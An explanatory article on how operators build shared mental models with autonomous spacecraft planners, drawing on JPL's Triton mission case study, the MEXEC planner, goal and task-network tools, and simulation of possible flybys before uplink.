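# Shared mental models between operators and autonomous spacecraft, and how user studies test them

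## Why operators need a shared model with an autonomous spacecraft

An autonomous spacecraft carries software that chooses and schedules some of its activities in flight. Ground personnel (the scientists, engineers and operators who plan for the spacecraft and analyse its data) send it goals, such as mapping part of a moon, and the software determines when and how to pursue them. In a conventional mission, people on the ground make those decisions and the spacecraft executes their commands as written.

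Members of a team have a shared mental model when their understanding of the goals, constraints and likely behaviour of the system they work with is accurate and compatible. The term comes from research on human teams, much of it military. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of the agency's robotic planetary missions, have adapted the idea for spacecraft operations because a spacecraft that chooses its own activities undermines operators' usual way of knowing what it is doing.

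### How a conventional mission runs

Missions plan on at least two timescales, often called strategic and tactical. For the Curiosity rover on Mars, strategic planning covers science campaigns and the rover's resources over weeks to months, while tactical planning uses newly arrived data to plan the next one to three Martian days. Planning takes far longer for spacecraft that orbit or tour a planet. The Cassini team planned its trajectory around Saturn ten years before the main mission and had a draft of the commands two years before. In the near-term cycle, which began about 20 weeks before execution, planners revised that draft to account for new discoveries and changes in the instruments. These figures come from *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023), a JPL account of current operations and how an onboard planner would change them.

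In each cycle, scientists first use planning tools to find when an instrument can see a target. Planners then place the chosen observations on a timeline with the engineering work the spacecraft needs, and check the result against the flight rules, the standing limits on what the vehicle may do. The team turns the timeline into a command sequence, a list of commands that usually have set times, checks the flight rules again and sends the list to the spacecraft, a step called the uplink. A simple onboard program then runs through the list without revising it in response to what the spacecraft encounters.

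The downlink brings back telemetry, the spacecraft's measurements and records of its own state. Some telemetry is time series, such as temperature or battery level. Some is event records, short messages that the flight software logs when something happens, and the rest is bulkier engineering data. Ground software raises an alarm when a value passes its limit or when two activities that should never overlap do. The downlink engineers have to confirm that the sequence executed correctly and that nothing broke a flight rule. They also have to determine the vehicle's state and health, because the next plan starts from there.

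Operators check much of a spacecraft's activity by comparing its telemetry with predictions. Uplink planners simulate a command sequence before sending it, to predict power, temperature, storage and other quantities. According to *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021), there is usually only one prediction for each quantity, so the comparison is fairly straightforward. If the telemetry matches the prediction, operators can be confident that all went well. JPL staff call linking telemetry back to the commands that produced it "closing the U". Even in these simpler cases it has taken effort, because uplink and downlink teams historically built their tools without much coordination. The Mars 2020 rover and Europa Clipper teams have worked hard to connect those tools.

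A conventional command sequence instructs the spacecraft, and anyone on the ground who can read it can learn almost everything the spacecraft will do. The sequence either runs as planned or exits early on a fault, and an operator can tell which happened without a clear understanding of how the flight software works.

### Why missions put a planner on board

The conventional cycle depends on the ground having time to look at the data and respond. Operators can control an Earth orbiter in nearly real time. Mars rover operators have only a few hours between receiving the day's data and their last chance to send commands, and the data's arrival time depends on relay orbiters, but a lander in trouble typically stops and waits for help. A spacecraft flying past a moon cannot stop, and a slow response to a fault can lose the mission. Radio signals take about four hours to travel between Neptune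 and Earth, so a spacecraft that requested instructions during a close flyby would receive them about eight hours later, when the best of the encounter would probably be over.

Low bandwidth prevents the spacecraft from sending every image home for people to sort through, especially since engineering and science data must share the same downlink. Some of the most valuable targets, such as a storm in Neptune's atmosphere or an eruption on one of its moons, are also brief and unpredictable, so operators cannot schedule commands for them in advance. Mars rovers already drive long distances on their own and collect data on targets that their software has selected. An onboard planner, which is software that chooses and schedules activities based on the goals it receives, takes over a larger share of the work. Castano and colleagues (2023) describe this as a transfer of some command authority from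 the ground to the spacecraft.

When a spacecraft schedules its own activities, operators no longer have a single prediction of what it will do. The onboard planner responds to the state of the spacecraft and its surroundings, so a small difference in either can produce a drastically different run. Each of those runs may still be "nominal", meaning that it correctly carries out the operators' intent. JPL's proposed process would generate thousands of predictions for one set of goals. A departure from the most likely prediction no longer shows that something broke, because the spacecraft may have replaced one task with another in response to something its camera picked up.

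Agreement with a prediction is also weaker evidence that the spacecraft is healthy, because onboard planning can hide a weak subsystem by working around it. If a battery delivers less energy than it should, a spacecraft following a command sequence shows a mismatch with the predicted curve. An onboard planner instead moves a task to later, so the spacecraft still meets its goals and the run resembles one of the many acceptable ones. Operators therefore have to inspect the vehicle's state more closely than before to catch faults that the software has compensated for.

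Operators have to understand the planner's choices with less information than they would like. The communication delay and low bandwidth that justify using an onboard planner also limit what the spacecraft can send back about its decisions. In 2021 Castano and colleagues noted that a mission may be unable to transmit the images that an event detector analysed, or the full state that the planner considered each time it replanned. Operators must infer what is missing from their knowledge of the spacecraft, its environment and the software, and from a good understanding of what the uplink team wanted. Missions today do not write all of that down. For instance, teams tend to work out which observations take priority in discussions, without recording the result. The team has to state these priorities explicitly for an onboard planner to use them.

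### The running example: Triton and a possible plume

To study these problems concretely, the JPL group invented a mission to Neptune and its large moon Triton. Drawing on earlier studies of real proposals, including Neptune Odyssey and Trident, it chose a set of orbits with several close flybys of Triton and a payload of two cameras, a spectrometer and an instrument for plasma and particles. The two-page version of *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, by Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, specifies that the trajectory stays fixed unless the ground changes it, so the software controls only what the spacecraft does along the way. In the scenario most relevant here, the spacecraft is mapping Triton as planned when its software detects a plume, a jet of material rising from the surface. The planner then adds observations of the plume with both cameras and the spectrometer, and replans the mapping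 to lose as little coverage as possible. JPL later used this scenario in role-play studies with its own mission staff.

The same set of goals can produce several different flybys. If no plume appears, the spacecraft returns an uninterrupted map. If a plume appears early in the pass, it returns a map with gaps and a set of plume images. The JPL group also wrote a scenario in which a camera resets halfway through mapping, and the planner rearranges the remaining frames to cover as much ground as the shorter time allows. All of these runs meet the goals. An engineer who compared telemetry from a plume flyby with the prediction for a plume-free one would see pointing, power and storage diverge from the moment of detection, even though nothing was wrong.

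### Mental models, single and shared

The psychologist Kenneth Craik wrote in 1943 that people think with "small-scale models" of reality, and Philip Johnson-Laird developed the idea into a theory of mental models in the early 1980s. A mental model is a working understanding of a system that lets a person describe, explain and predict it. People hold these models in long-term memory and can "run" them to consider what would happen if something changed. The models are simplified and sometimes wrong. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of this literature, repeats an example from the psychologist Donald Norman: people press the clear key on a calculator many more times than necessary, which works but reflects a poor understanding of the calculator.

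Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse extended the concept to teams in 1993, in work on team training. They hypothesized that people who hold similar models of their task and of each other can predict what their teammates will need and do, and so coordinate better. Bisbey et al. give the example of a surgical team whose nurses and physicians are each expert in their own role but can anticipate each other and know whom to look to when a problem arises. Reasonable evidence supports the hypothesis for human teams. In a field study of 71 military combat teams, for example, similarity in members' models of the task and of the teamwork predicted team performance.

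Under the 1993 proposal, each team member may hold as many as four mental models. One covers the task and its possible outcomes, one the equipment, one the teammates and their tendencies, and one the way the team interacts, including its roles and channels of communication. Most of a spacecraft team fits this scheme easily, but the planner could belong in two places. A flight engineer could class it as equipment, because it is a complicated part of the vehicle, or as a teammate, because it takes a goal and uses discretion in carrying it out. Later writers mostly merged the four into a task model and a team model, and the planner could still fit in either.

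Team members can share a model while knowing different things. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, stress that teams rely on their members' different expertise, and that members may even disagree if they understand their differences well enough to coordinate. A thermal engineer on a Neptune mission does not need to know the plume scientist's geology. How much overlap a team needs also depends on its work. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), who pooled earlier studies of how researchers measure shared models, contrast action teams in medicine and the military, whose members must anticipate one another under time pressure, with teams such as software designers, whose work centres on knowledge and decisions. Spacecraft operations have features of both. Operators deliberate for days or weeks, but the planner acts within minutes and out of contact,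 so operators have to do all their anticipating beforehand.

### What the planner holds

In the 2021 JPL design, the spacecraft's side of the shared model starts with goals, which ground personnel use to express their intent. A goal is a desired state or a high-level activity, such as monitoring for plumes. Ground tools merge the goals into a task network, a graph that records each task's required conditions, effects on the spacecraft, resource use, and order and priority relative to other tasks. The team sends this graph to the spacecraft, where the planner (in the case study MEXEC, a JPL program for planning and execution) uses it along with the vehicle's current state and predictions of how that state will change as tasks run. Event detectors add information about the surroundings, such as whether a plume is in view.

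The planner's forecast of the spacecraft's battery may drift from the battery's actual state, which is why the JPL group wants a tool that compares the planner's predictions with the state that engineers reconstruct on the ground. A detector misses plumes too faint to reach its threshold. The onboard software also leaves out some of what the team cares about. The task network may give plume observations priority over mapping, for example, but it does not contain the scientific argument for that ranking, so in a situation the team did not foresee, the planner can use only the ranking.

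People and software can interpret the same file differently. Lindley and colleagues make this point about office and research work with AI agents, where a stored plan persists while its significance changes, and it also applies to spacecraft. A scientist who reads "observe plume, high priority" may assume that the priority does not apply over the one strip of Triton that no later flyby will cover. Unless somebody encodes that exception, the planner will apply the priority there too.

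### Can software share a mental model?

In 2021, Castano and colleagues at JPL wrote of "a common model between the ground personnel and the onboard algorithms", which suggests that people and software both hold the model. Researchers disagree over whether software can do this.

One argument that a spacecraft can share a mental model with its operator rests on a definition that Catholijn Jonker and colleagues proposed in 2010. They argued that two models are shared to the extent that they give the same answers to the same questions about the task and the team. The definition does not mention minds, and they framed it to treat people and software agents interchangeably. Suppose an operator and the spacecraft's planner agree on whether the spacecraft will break off mapping for a plume when its storage is nearly full. If they also agree across the other cases that matter, it is hard to say what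 more sharing would require. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report on military uses of AI, reasons similarly about teams. It notes that soldiers have long worked with dogs and other animals, so team membership should depend on what an actor does, knows and contributes. A rifle does not qualify because it has no interdependent role. Software that takes on part of a joint task with some independence could qualify, without gaining equal authority or responsibility.

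There is also some experimental support. *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making* (2023), a doctoral dissertation from Georgia Tech, reports that pairs of one person and one software agent did better when each had a model of the other. When only one had a model, the effects were mixed. If the software's model of the person affects the result, it is useful to have a separate term for it.

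Those who would reserve the term for people can argue that the planner lacks an essential part of a shared model. In the 1993 sense, a shared model covers the teammates as well as the task, and software built for a specific job generally has no model of its users. MEXEC schedules observations, but nothing in the JPL description has it predicting what the thermal engineer expects. Much of its behaviour is also hard-coded, so operators and the planner can converge only if the operators change their model, whereas two people could each adjust. On this view, operators model the planner as a pilot models an aircraft, and "sharing" overstates what is only an accurate model of it.

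Calling an AI system a teammate may also do harm. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the term because he thinks it will leave users "misled, deceived, and disappointed", and he prefers terms like supertool that keep the human in control. In spaceflight, an operator who believes that the planner understands the mission may expect it to protect something that nobody wrote into the goals. The National Academies committee granted that such arguments have merit and that AI systems of the time fell well short of being effective teammates, but kept the metaphor because it draws attention to what a good teammate would have to do.

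Experiments have not settled whether operators need a shared model. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* criticizes the best-known attempt to build such models into robots, a framework that Matthias Scheutz and colleagues designed in 2017. Felix Gervits and colleagues used it in 2020 to claim the first empirical support for shared mental models in human–agent teams. But only the robots shared a model in that experiment, and nobody elicited the human participant's model to compare with theirs. The review found that, as of 2022, no study had taken measurements from both the human and the software members of a team. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) attributes the shortage of such studies partly to the difficulty of defining an AI's "mental model". The later Georgia Tech result is encouraging, but it concerns decision aids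 working alongside one person, which is very different from operating a spacecraft four light-hours away.

Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research use a vocabulary that avoids most of the dispute. They distinguish people's mental models, machines' representations, and the observable compatibility of what both do. They say that an agent "understands" only as shorthand for its representations and actions. Their framework comes from case studies of knowledge work and has not been tested prospectively, but the distinction does not depend on such a test. It suits a spacecraft well, because operators have mental models, the planner has a task network and a state estimate, and anyone can check whether the planner's actions match what the operators expected and wanted.

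The remaining disagreement is whether the software needs to predict the operators. During a Triton flyby it hardly needs to, because no one on Earth can act in time. The operators do need to predict the planner, so what matters most is that they share a model of it with each other. The case for a two-sided model is stronger after the flyby, when the spacecraft has to select a few kilobytes of explanation to send home. Software that represented what its operators expected could identify which of its choices were likely to surprise them. This is conjecture about future designs, and JPL's proposal does not rely on it.

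### Agreeing, being right, trusting and being aware

If the planner's behaviour is fixed, testing whether operators agree with one another is not enough. Team researchers distinguish similarity, the degree to which members hold the same model, from accuracy, the degree to which their models are correct. As Nancy Cooke, who did much of the early work on measuring team knowledge, put it, "all team members could have similar knowledge and they could all be wrong". Jonker and colleagues leave accuracy out of their definition of sharing, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus excluded studies that did not compare teammates with one another. That is reasonable for some purposes. People in a corridor, for example, only need to pass on the same side, and either side works.

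A team can agree about what a spacecraft's software will do and still be wrong. If everyone on the Triton team believes the planner will finish its current strip of the map before it turns to a plume, but it in fact breaks off at once, they will coordinate smoothly around a false expectation. The 2022 review concludes more generally that wherever an AI's behaviour is fixed, there is a correct set of expectations for the human to adopt, which makes the question largely one of accuracy. Studies summarised in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people with more accurate perceptions of an AI agent tend to do better in a team with it. The effect is not uniformly strong, and at least one study of human teams found accuracy only marginally significant.

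Operators' mental models still need to be similar to one another's. Downlink engineers have to judge whether the spacecraft's behaviour fits the uplink team's intent, which is hard to do if the two groups mean different things by the same goal. Ideally, the team understands the software correctly and agrees on what it wanted the spacecraft to do. A team can have one without the other, or wrongly feel that it has both. Researchers call this feeling perceived mutual understanding and treat it as separate from the actual overlap between mental models.

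Trust, the willingness to rely on the software, is different from understanding it. In their summary of the Neptune case study, Castano and colleagues say that scientists and engineers must understand the autonomy and must also develop trust that it will carry out their intent. By 2023 the JPL group counted trust among the most significant barriers to adoption. The National Academies committee likewise lists the ability to understand and predict an AI system separately from appropriate trust in it. An operator may rely on a planner after a dozen uneventful flybys without knowing how it ranks goals, while another who knows exactly how it ranks them may decline to use it near a target that the mission will have only one chance to observe. A 2018 study by Nader Hanna and Deborah Richards found that people who reported better shared models with a virtual teammate also trusted it more. But the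 participants rated their own models, so the result links trust to a feeling of understanding and is weak evidence about correct understanding.

Situation awareness is knowledge of a system's current state and of what it is about to do. Mica Endsley, who developed the concept largely from studies of air combat, divides it into perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending them and projecting them forward. A mental model persists from one situation to the next, while situation awareness is what a person gets by applying the model to the information at hand. Researchers confuse the two fairly often, for example by asking a pilot what air traffic control will say next and treating the answer as a measure of the pilot's model. With a distant spacecraft, an operator can have one without the other. Even an operator with a flawless model of the planner does not know whether there was a plume while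 the signal is in transit. Once the telemetry arrives, an operator who has every channel on the screen but a poor model of the planner can see when mapping stopped but not why.

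## Stating goals, priorities and constraints the spacecraft can act on

Mission teams work out much of what they want from a spacecraft by talking. On the Mars rover missions, scientists looking for traces of ancient life negotiate with geologists and atmospheric scientists over what to observe next. Instrument engineers advise them on how to collect the data, and vehicle engineers tell them how much power, time and storage they can use. The meeting produces an exact plan, and someone who was there can later explain to a colleague why it includes a particular observation. An onboard planner doesn't have access to those explanations, so the team has to write its reasons into the goals.

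### How Mars planning teams arrive at what they want

*Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (Chan, Argueta and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with ten people who operate the Curiosity and Perseverance rovers. The researchers, from California State University Northridge and JPL, asked how operators convey their intent to one another, to learn how they might one day convey it to a spacecraft. Each interview lasted 45 to 90 minutes. Six participants had worked on both rovers and four only on Curiosity. Seven were veterans of Mars operations, and all but one worked at JPL. Most had held more than one job. Seven had experience coordinating between teams, and five had engineering experience.

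The researchers transcribed the interviews, coded the passages that described planning or negotiation, and kept a category only if it applied in at least three planning situations. They identified 14 functions that people perform and grouped them into three roles. "Corporate knowledge gluers" keep track of the mission's history and bring absent or rotating colleagues up to date. "Bridge builders" explain scientists and engineers to each other and broker compromises. "Efficiency optimizers" point out constraints, narrow the options and keep the team focused on the decisions due before the deadline.

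Several of these functions consist of repairing incomplete requests. One operator described hearing "two requests that sounded slightly contradictory" and asking the team to clarify them. Others explain how much power or time an observation would use, or warn that today's choice will compromise an objective months away. The missions created some of these jobs only months after operations began, once the need for better coordination had become obvious. With an onboard planner, a contradiction that nobody catches on the ground may surface during a flyby, when it is too late to consult the scientists who made the requests.

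Bridge building accounted for 40 percent of the quotations, more than either of the other roles. That ranking deserves little weight because the percentages are based on only 89 quotations, and most of the interviewees had been coordinators themselves, so they were likely to talk about coordination.

Rover teams don't specify their activities exactly until the final planning session. Scientists start with rough estimates of what they might observe and what resources they will have. As new data arrives and engineers simulate the options, the scientists discover what they want by comparing possible plans and arguing about them. Chan and colleagues point out that this conflicts with a common assumption in research on automated planning, that users can state their intent perfectly at the start. They argue that if a planner requires a perfect statement of intent, real teams may be unable to supply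 one.

Everyone interviewed for the study worked on missions that people plan on the ground, so it does not show how well the same scientists would do at stating goals. They may find this harder, because a rover scientist usually chooses between targets already in an image, while a scientist on the Triton mission has to decide in advance how much mapping to give up for a plume that may not exist. The right choice may also depend on how much storage is left when the plume appears.

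### Writing the intent down

A spacecraft needs complete decision logic on board even to choose between continuing a map and breaking off to observe a plume. Planning teams can usually be less thorough, because if no plume appears, they never have to decide how much of the map one would be worth. Vaquero, Rossi and colleagues (2022), in *A Knowledge Engineering Framework for Mission Operations of Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft*, add that people may be unable to state formally what they want, or may not fully understand the trade-offs. The JPL group therefore designed a process that draws out intent in stages, starting before launch and continuing through the mission, with revisions before each flyby.

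The process organizes intent into campaigns, which are coordinated sets of observations that serve science objectives. A campaign contains goals, such as surveying the magnetosphere, and metrics, which measure progress towards the goals and have a valid range or target. In one of JPL's examples, the mission must observe at least ten plumes, and each plume counts for 10 percent of the campaign. Metrics can also cover engineering limits, such as how much of a resource the spacecraft may use or how often it may repeat a command because of delays.

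Teams also record variability, meaning the ways the spacecraft and its surroundings might depart from the expected case. They may enter a probability that a camera will fail, a range of durations for an activity, or an estimate of how many plumes are active. The last part of a campaign is the relationships between its goals, including which take priority and which depend on another's result. Castano and colleagues single out these relationships as critical to record.

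Most of the metrics and variability information stays on the ground, where the team uses it in simulations before uplink. In the 2022 design, the probabilistic models of activities sat outside the task network. The onboard planner may therefore have the goal of observing plumes and its priority, but not the target of ten plumes or any estimate of how rare they are. If the mission has already observed ten and the scientists would now prefer an unbroken map, someone has to change the goal or its priority. An operator who has just entered the target in a form could easily assume that the spacecraft will use it.

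Scientists may also ask for more than the spacecraft can do. A conventional team has to cut observations until the plan fits. In JPL's process, the team can leave them in and rank them, accepting that the lowest-ranked will probably not happen. This spares scientists some painful cuts, but the ranking matters much more because the planner will use it to make the cuts in flight.

### From separate requests to one task network

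JPL designed separate tools for different users so that they could work in their own vocabulary. Scientists use the Science Planning tool to search upcoming flybys for chances to make an observation. They specify the geometry and imaging conditions they need, click on a target on a 3D model of the moon, and see the area the instrument would cover and any conflicts with existing goals. They can then add the observation to a campaign. They can also make one goal conditional on another, for example by asking the spacecraft to monitor a spot on Triton and take follow-up images if it detects a plume there.

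The tool runs a copy of the planner on the ground to check whether the most likely scenario breaks any constraints, and shows how the new goal would affect progress on each campaign. Its screens would not suit a rover because the tool was built for a spacecraft making many flybys, but the underlying task network is common to both.

In the Metric Specification tool, users pick a template for counting observations or hours, or supply a script when progress depends on analysing an image. They can link several combinations of goals to one science question. The link records that one set of data could substitute for another, which teams often leave implicit.

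Engineers and mission planners mostly work in the Task Network tool, which displays tasks as a graph. They can trace which task provides a condition another needs, see who wrote each task, and compare the result with a predicted timeline. When a goal doesn't fit into the schedule, the tool flags it and suggests likely reasons. Goals from the Science Planning tool arrive as tasks, and the team merges them into one master network using functions similar to those programmers use to merge code changes in Git.

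Merging task networks can reveal that two tasks need the same camera at the same moment, but it is much less likely to reveal that two scientists who both typed "high priority" meant different things. A network can be free of technical conflicts while the people who wrote it still disagree about what it should achieve, so the whole team reviews a preliminary prediction before running more detailed simulations.

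The JPL group first tested these designs as mock-ups. By 2023, the Task Network tool was in use for strategic planning on CADRE, a project for a team of small lunar rovers. *Mission Operations Planning for Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (2023), a JPL research poster, reports that the tool drastically improved modelling time and that both specialists and non-specialists could use it to build and inspect goals. These results are qualitative and come from the tool's developers. The poster's first recommendation to future missions is not to underestimate the work of modelling intent.

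### The autonomy engineer

Under JPL's proposal, scientists maintain models of their instruments and the environment, subsystem engineers maintain models of their parts of the spacecraft, and a mission planner oversees the integrated plan. None of these people is responsible for how the planning software behaves when it combines everything, so the proposal adds an autonomy engineer, who is responsible for the behaviour of the onboard software as a whole. The autonomy engineer also oversees the merging of requests into the master network before uplink.

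Chan and colleagues expected that more autonomous missions would need a specialist between science and autonomy, similar to the coordinator who carries requests between scientists and engineers on a current mission. In 2023 Castano and colleagues reported that early user studies had found that this role, the autonomy engineer, made operations much easier. They attributed this to the engineer's knowledge of both conventional operations and the planner. Someone with that background can explain the planner's behaviour in terms scientists already use, and adjust their expectations when the planner does not act like a command sequence.

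JPL's *Operations for Autonomy* (2023) recommends having an autonomy engineer in downlink as well as uplink, because someone who helped write the goals can explain them to the engineers who analyse the flyby.

However, there is little evidence that the role helps. In the first of JPL's role-plays, the person who played the autonomy engineer came from the design team and already knew the scenario. The participants may have benefited from the role itself or from having a designer in the room. The published accounts do not compare teams with and without an autonomy engineer.

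The autonomy engineer role may also concentrate understanding in one person. If scientists learn to ask the engineer what the planner will do, the team can function well even though most of its members have a poor mental model of the software. Chan and colleagues warn against making the specialist a single point of failure and recommend tools that simplify the job.

### What the planner reads

MEXEC, the planner in JPL's case study, began as a prototype for Europa Clipper. JPL was concerned that radiation around Jupiter would reset the spacecraft's computer during a flyby, and wanted software that could quickly resume science afterwards. A command sequence records what to do and when, but usually not why, so it offers little basis for deciding what to salvage after an interruption. MEXEC works from tasks that include some of the reasons.

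In *MEXEC* (Troesch, Mirza and colleagues, 2020), each task has a priority and a command, which may start a whole command sequence. Its "constraints" are conditions that must hold before, during or at the end of the task, and its "impacts" are the changes it should make to the spacecraft's state. Whoever writes the task can limit how long it may wait for its conditions and specify when to skip it. A task can also include a contingency, such as adding a recovery task from a stored template if the original task fails.

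MEXEC keeps a timeline for each state or resource that the tasks involve, such as power or storage. It projects the effects of scheduled tasks along these timelines and looks for a time when each new task would fit without breaking a constraint. Shortly before a task is due to start, the planner passes it to another module, the executive, which rechecks its conditions against the spacecraft's latest state. If a task fails, the executive reports it and the planner can build a new schedule.

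Operators cannot tell from a priority number alone how the planner will use it. MEXEC lets each mission use its own scheduling algorithm, and JPL used different ones in its two main experiments. A high number might guarantee a task first choice of times on one mission but have less influence on another. Scientists need to know the scheduling rule as well as the ranking, or they may agree on the numbers and still expect the wrong behaviour.

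The experiments also showed how much information is implicit in a command sequence. Both involved ASTERIA, a small satellite that carried a space telescope. In September 2019, MEXEC ran the satellite's normal operations in orbit, including observations of the Moon and the asteroid Vesta, using task networks that the team had translated from ordinary command sequences. Commands in a sequence run in the order listed, but tasks in a network don't do so by default. To preserve the order, the team gave each task a condition that a counter must have reached a certain value, and an effect that raised the counter by one.

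Translation also uncovered an assumption about what "complete" meant. When a task started a command sequence, ASTERIA reported the task complete as soon as the sequence launched, even though the sequence was still running. If the sequence took longer than expected, the next task could begin before it finished. The team saw this happen in ground tests and added a rule that no task could start while a sequence was running. After that, every network executed in the right order, with occasional one-second delays.

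Contact with ASTERIA was lost before the second experiment, so the team ran it on a ground testbed. The satellite turned itself with spinning wheels, which accumulated momentum, and too much would trigger an automatic shutdown. The task network included a monitor that would fail at a threshold below the shutdown limit. All science observations required the monitor to be running, so the planner would drop them until the satellite had shed its excess momentum. The engineers did not put this condition on tasks for communicating with Earth, because they wanted those to go ahead regardless. The momentum crossed the threshold four times, and MEXEC recovered and resumed observations each time. All four crossings fell between tasks, so the run did not test what would happen to an observation already under way.

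### One request, worked through

JPL's *Mission Operations Planning for Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (2022), a research poster, contrasts what scientists want with the steps a spacecraft takes to get it. The scientists want more than 15 hours of magnetometer data, plus five observations at sun angles of 10, 30 and 45 degrees if the spacecraft detects plumes. The spacecraft's steps are to sleep for two hours, wake, warm up and turn on the instrument, then turn on the camera.

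Five observations do not divide evenly among three sun angles, and the poster does not say whether this request is for five in total, spread across the angles in any way, or five at each angle, which would make 15. A colleague would probably ask which the scientist meant, but software that receives a task network needs the number for each angle, so somebody has to decide before uplink.

Suppose the scientist wants five in total and does not mind how they are distributed. The table shows a simplified task network, with invented storage figures. The spacecraft has 100 units of storage, and the images it takes to search for plumes use a negligible amount.

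| Task | Conditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Warm up magnetometer | Spacecraft awake, enough power | Magnetometer ready |
| Record magnetometer data for one hour (repeatable) | Magnetometer ready throughout, 3 units of storage free | One more hour recorded, 3 units used |
| Watch for plumes | Camera on | Marks a plume as detected if the software finds one |
| Observe plume (up to five times) | Plume detected, sun at one of the three angles, 10 units of storage free | One more observation, 10 units used |

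Engineers describe each step and its conditions, while the planner decides when to wake the spacecraft and which hours to record. In theory everything fits, because sixteen hours of magnetometer data would use 48 units and five plume observations would use 50, for a total of 98.

Now suppose no plume appears for a long time. The request is for "more than" 15 hours of magnetometer data, with no upper limit, so the planner keeps recording. By the time the software detects a plume, the spacecraft has 25 hours of data, which take up 75 units of storage and leave room for only two plume observations. The planner has met the magnetometer goal, respected the storage limit and started on the plume as soon as it could. But the scientists would gladly have given up nine surplus hours of magnetometer data for the other three observations. They had never stated this preference because in a planning meeting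 the question would have come up when it mattered.

Giving plume observations the highest priority would make no difference in this network, because the planner cannot schedule plume tasks until the software detects a plume. Until then, it has no plume task to weigh against another hour of magnetometer data, and by the time the priority takes effect, the storage is used up.

The team has to write a reserve as well as a ranking. It can make the first 16 hours of recording mandatory and allow further hours only if each would leave at least 50 units free. The spacecraft then stops recording at 48 units and has room for all five observations. The reserve also needs an end time, since otherwise the spacecraft would keep half its storage empty after its last chance to see a plume. If no plume appears, the magnetometer team may lose hours of data. Whether the chance of a plume justifies that loss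 is a scientific judgement that the team can make only by returning to the kind of negotiation Chan and colleagues observed.

JPL's 2023 poster continues the example at downlink. The spacecraft has reached its image storage limit, skipped the remaining plume observations and taken more magnetometer data. If images have their own storage allocation, this may be what the team wanted, because the extra magnetometer data takes no space from plume images. If both kinds of data share the same storage, it may be what the reserve was meant to prevent. The original request is consistent with either interpretation.

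### Other ways to state intent

Missions have used several arrangements that fall between a fixed command sequence and a full set of goals. Engineers on the Spitzer space telescope used a sequencing language in which commands could run relative to the end of earlier ones, so the telescope could fill spare time with observations from a list that people had already chosen. The software did not predict its future resources or replan, which made its behaviour easier to anticipate but limited how it could use the spare time.

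For Rosetta, the European mission to a comet, a ground scheduler called ASPEN-RSS took science campaigns as its input. Its language could express a campaign and its constraints compactly, and the scheduler tracked metrics and showed users which constraints prevented an observation from fitting. JPL's campaigns draw heavily on ASPEN-RSS. JPL also worked on a scheduling language for Europa Clipper, in connection with a ground planning tool called Merlin. With such tools, people state their intent to software on Earth and can inspect the schedule before they send it. If the scheduler fills the storage too early, someone can see this on the timeline and revise the request. An onboard planner produces its schedule when the team can no longer object to it, so the team has to check the goals against many simulated flybys instead.

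Rover teams also think in campaigns, but on Curiosity people translate those campaigns into activities every few days. They can see from the next set of images whether they got what they wanted, and if they translated a campaign poorly, they lose a day or so of work. JPL based its Neptune tools partly on the systems the Perseverance team uses to capture intent, but a Neptune spacecraft might not get a second chance at the same target.

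The 2023 poster recommends that missions allow both command sequences and high-level tasks. MEXEC supports this because a task's command can start a sequence. Engineers could keep a delicate instrument warm-up as a fixed list of steps, which they already know how to verify, and let the planner decide when to run it. Using both also gives operators less new behaviour to learn at once.

Scientists could also type a request in ordinary English and have a large language model draft the task network. They would not need to learn a formal notation, and they could revise the request over several exchanges as they saw its consequences, which could suit how they form their intent. However, a model drafting the magnetometer request would have to fill in the same gaps as a person would, and it might do so without notifying anyone.

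Some checks on such a draft are easy to automate. MEXEC already rejects a network that does not fit in its memory or that breaks its assumptions about tasks, and a ground copy of the planner can test whether the goals are compatible in the likely case. But a draft that asks for 15 plume observations instead of five could pass both checks if the storage were large enough. To catch this error, the scientist needs to see a case in which the possible readings lead to different actions, such as a flyby on which the spacecraft has taken five images and still has room for more, and say what the spacecraft should do next. Having the model translate its network back into English would not be enough, because "five observations at 10, 30 and 45 degrees" would still be ambiguous.

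## Predicting what the spacecraft may do before the goals are sent

A team that has merged its goals into a task network still doesn't know what the spacecraft will do, so JPL's process has it simulate the planner's response. The team changes whatever it dislikes and simulates again until it is ready to uplink the goals. Castano and colleagues call this the model-predict-adjust process and consider it key to building trust in the software, because people see how the planner behaves while they can still change its instructions.

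Each round begins with the quick check, which runs on a ground copy of MEXEC and covers only the nominal case, the most likely scenario. Scientists can repeat it after every edit. The Task Network tool shows the resulting timeline beside a log of the planner's decisions and any constraint violations. Users can select a moment to see which task was active and how much power or storage was left, or replay the planning cycles one by one to see how the planner built the schedule. Once the whole team accepts this preliminary result, they move on to outcome prediction, which simulates many possible executions of the same goals.

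The quick check can pass a set of goals that will often disappoint the people who wrote them. One example is the request for magnetometer data and plume observations without the storage reserve. If most flybys have no plume, the nominal case has none either. The planner then records magnetometer data throughout without breaking any constraint, and the goals pass. Storage runs short only when a plume appears late.

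### Specifying what can vary

Predicting outcomes requires a list of what could differ from the nominal case and a model of how each item might vary. JPL's Variability tool covers camera faults, how long tasks may take, how much power they may draw, how much data they may produce, and the number, size and timing of plumes. Engineers supply the entries about the spacecraft, and scientists supply those about its surroundings.

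Some entries are a single probability, such as a 2 percent chance that a camera resets, and others are distributions. Vaquero and colleagues mention two distributions for the duration of an activity: the Gaussian, which is symmetrical about its average, and the PERT distribution, which an engineer can define with a shortest, a most likely and a longest value. PERT suits tasks that can overrun by more than they can finish early. Suppose an instrument usually warms up in 10 minutes but may take from 8 to 24. The PERT average is (8 + 4 × 10 + 24) / 6, or 12 minutes. Five such tasks in a row would take 50 minutes in the nominal case but 60 on average, so a schedule that barely passes the quick check will usually run late.

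The team can revise these models at any point in the mission. One flyby may show that the magnetosphere model needs adjusting, and several may improve the estimate of how long plumes last at a particular site. Early in a Neptune mission, the scientific entries would be little more than educated guesses, since the only spacecraft to have visited Triton is Voyager 2, which flew past in 1989.

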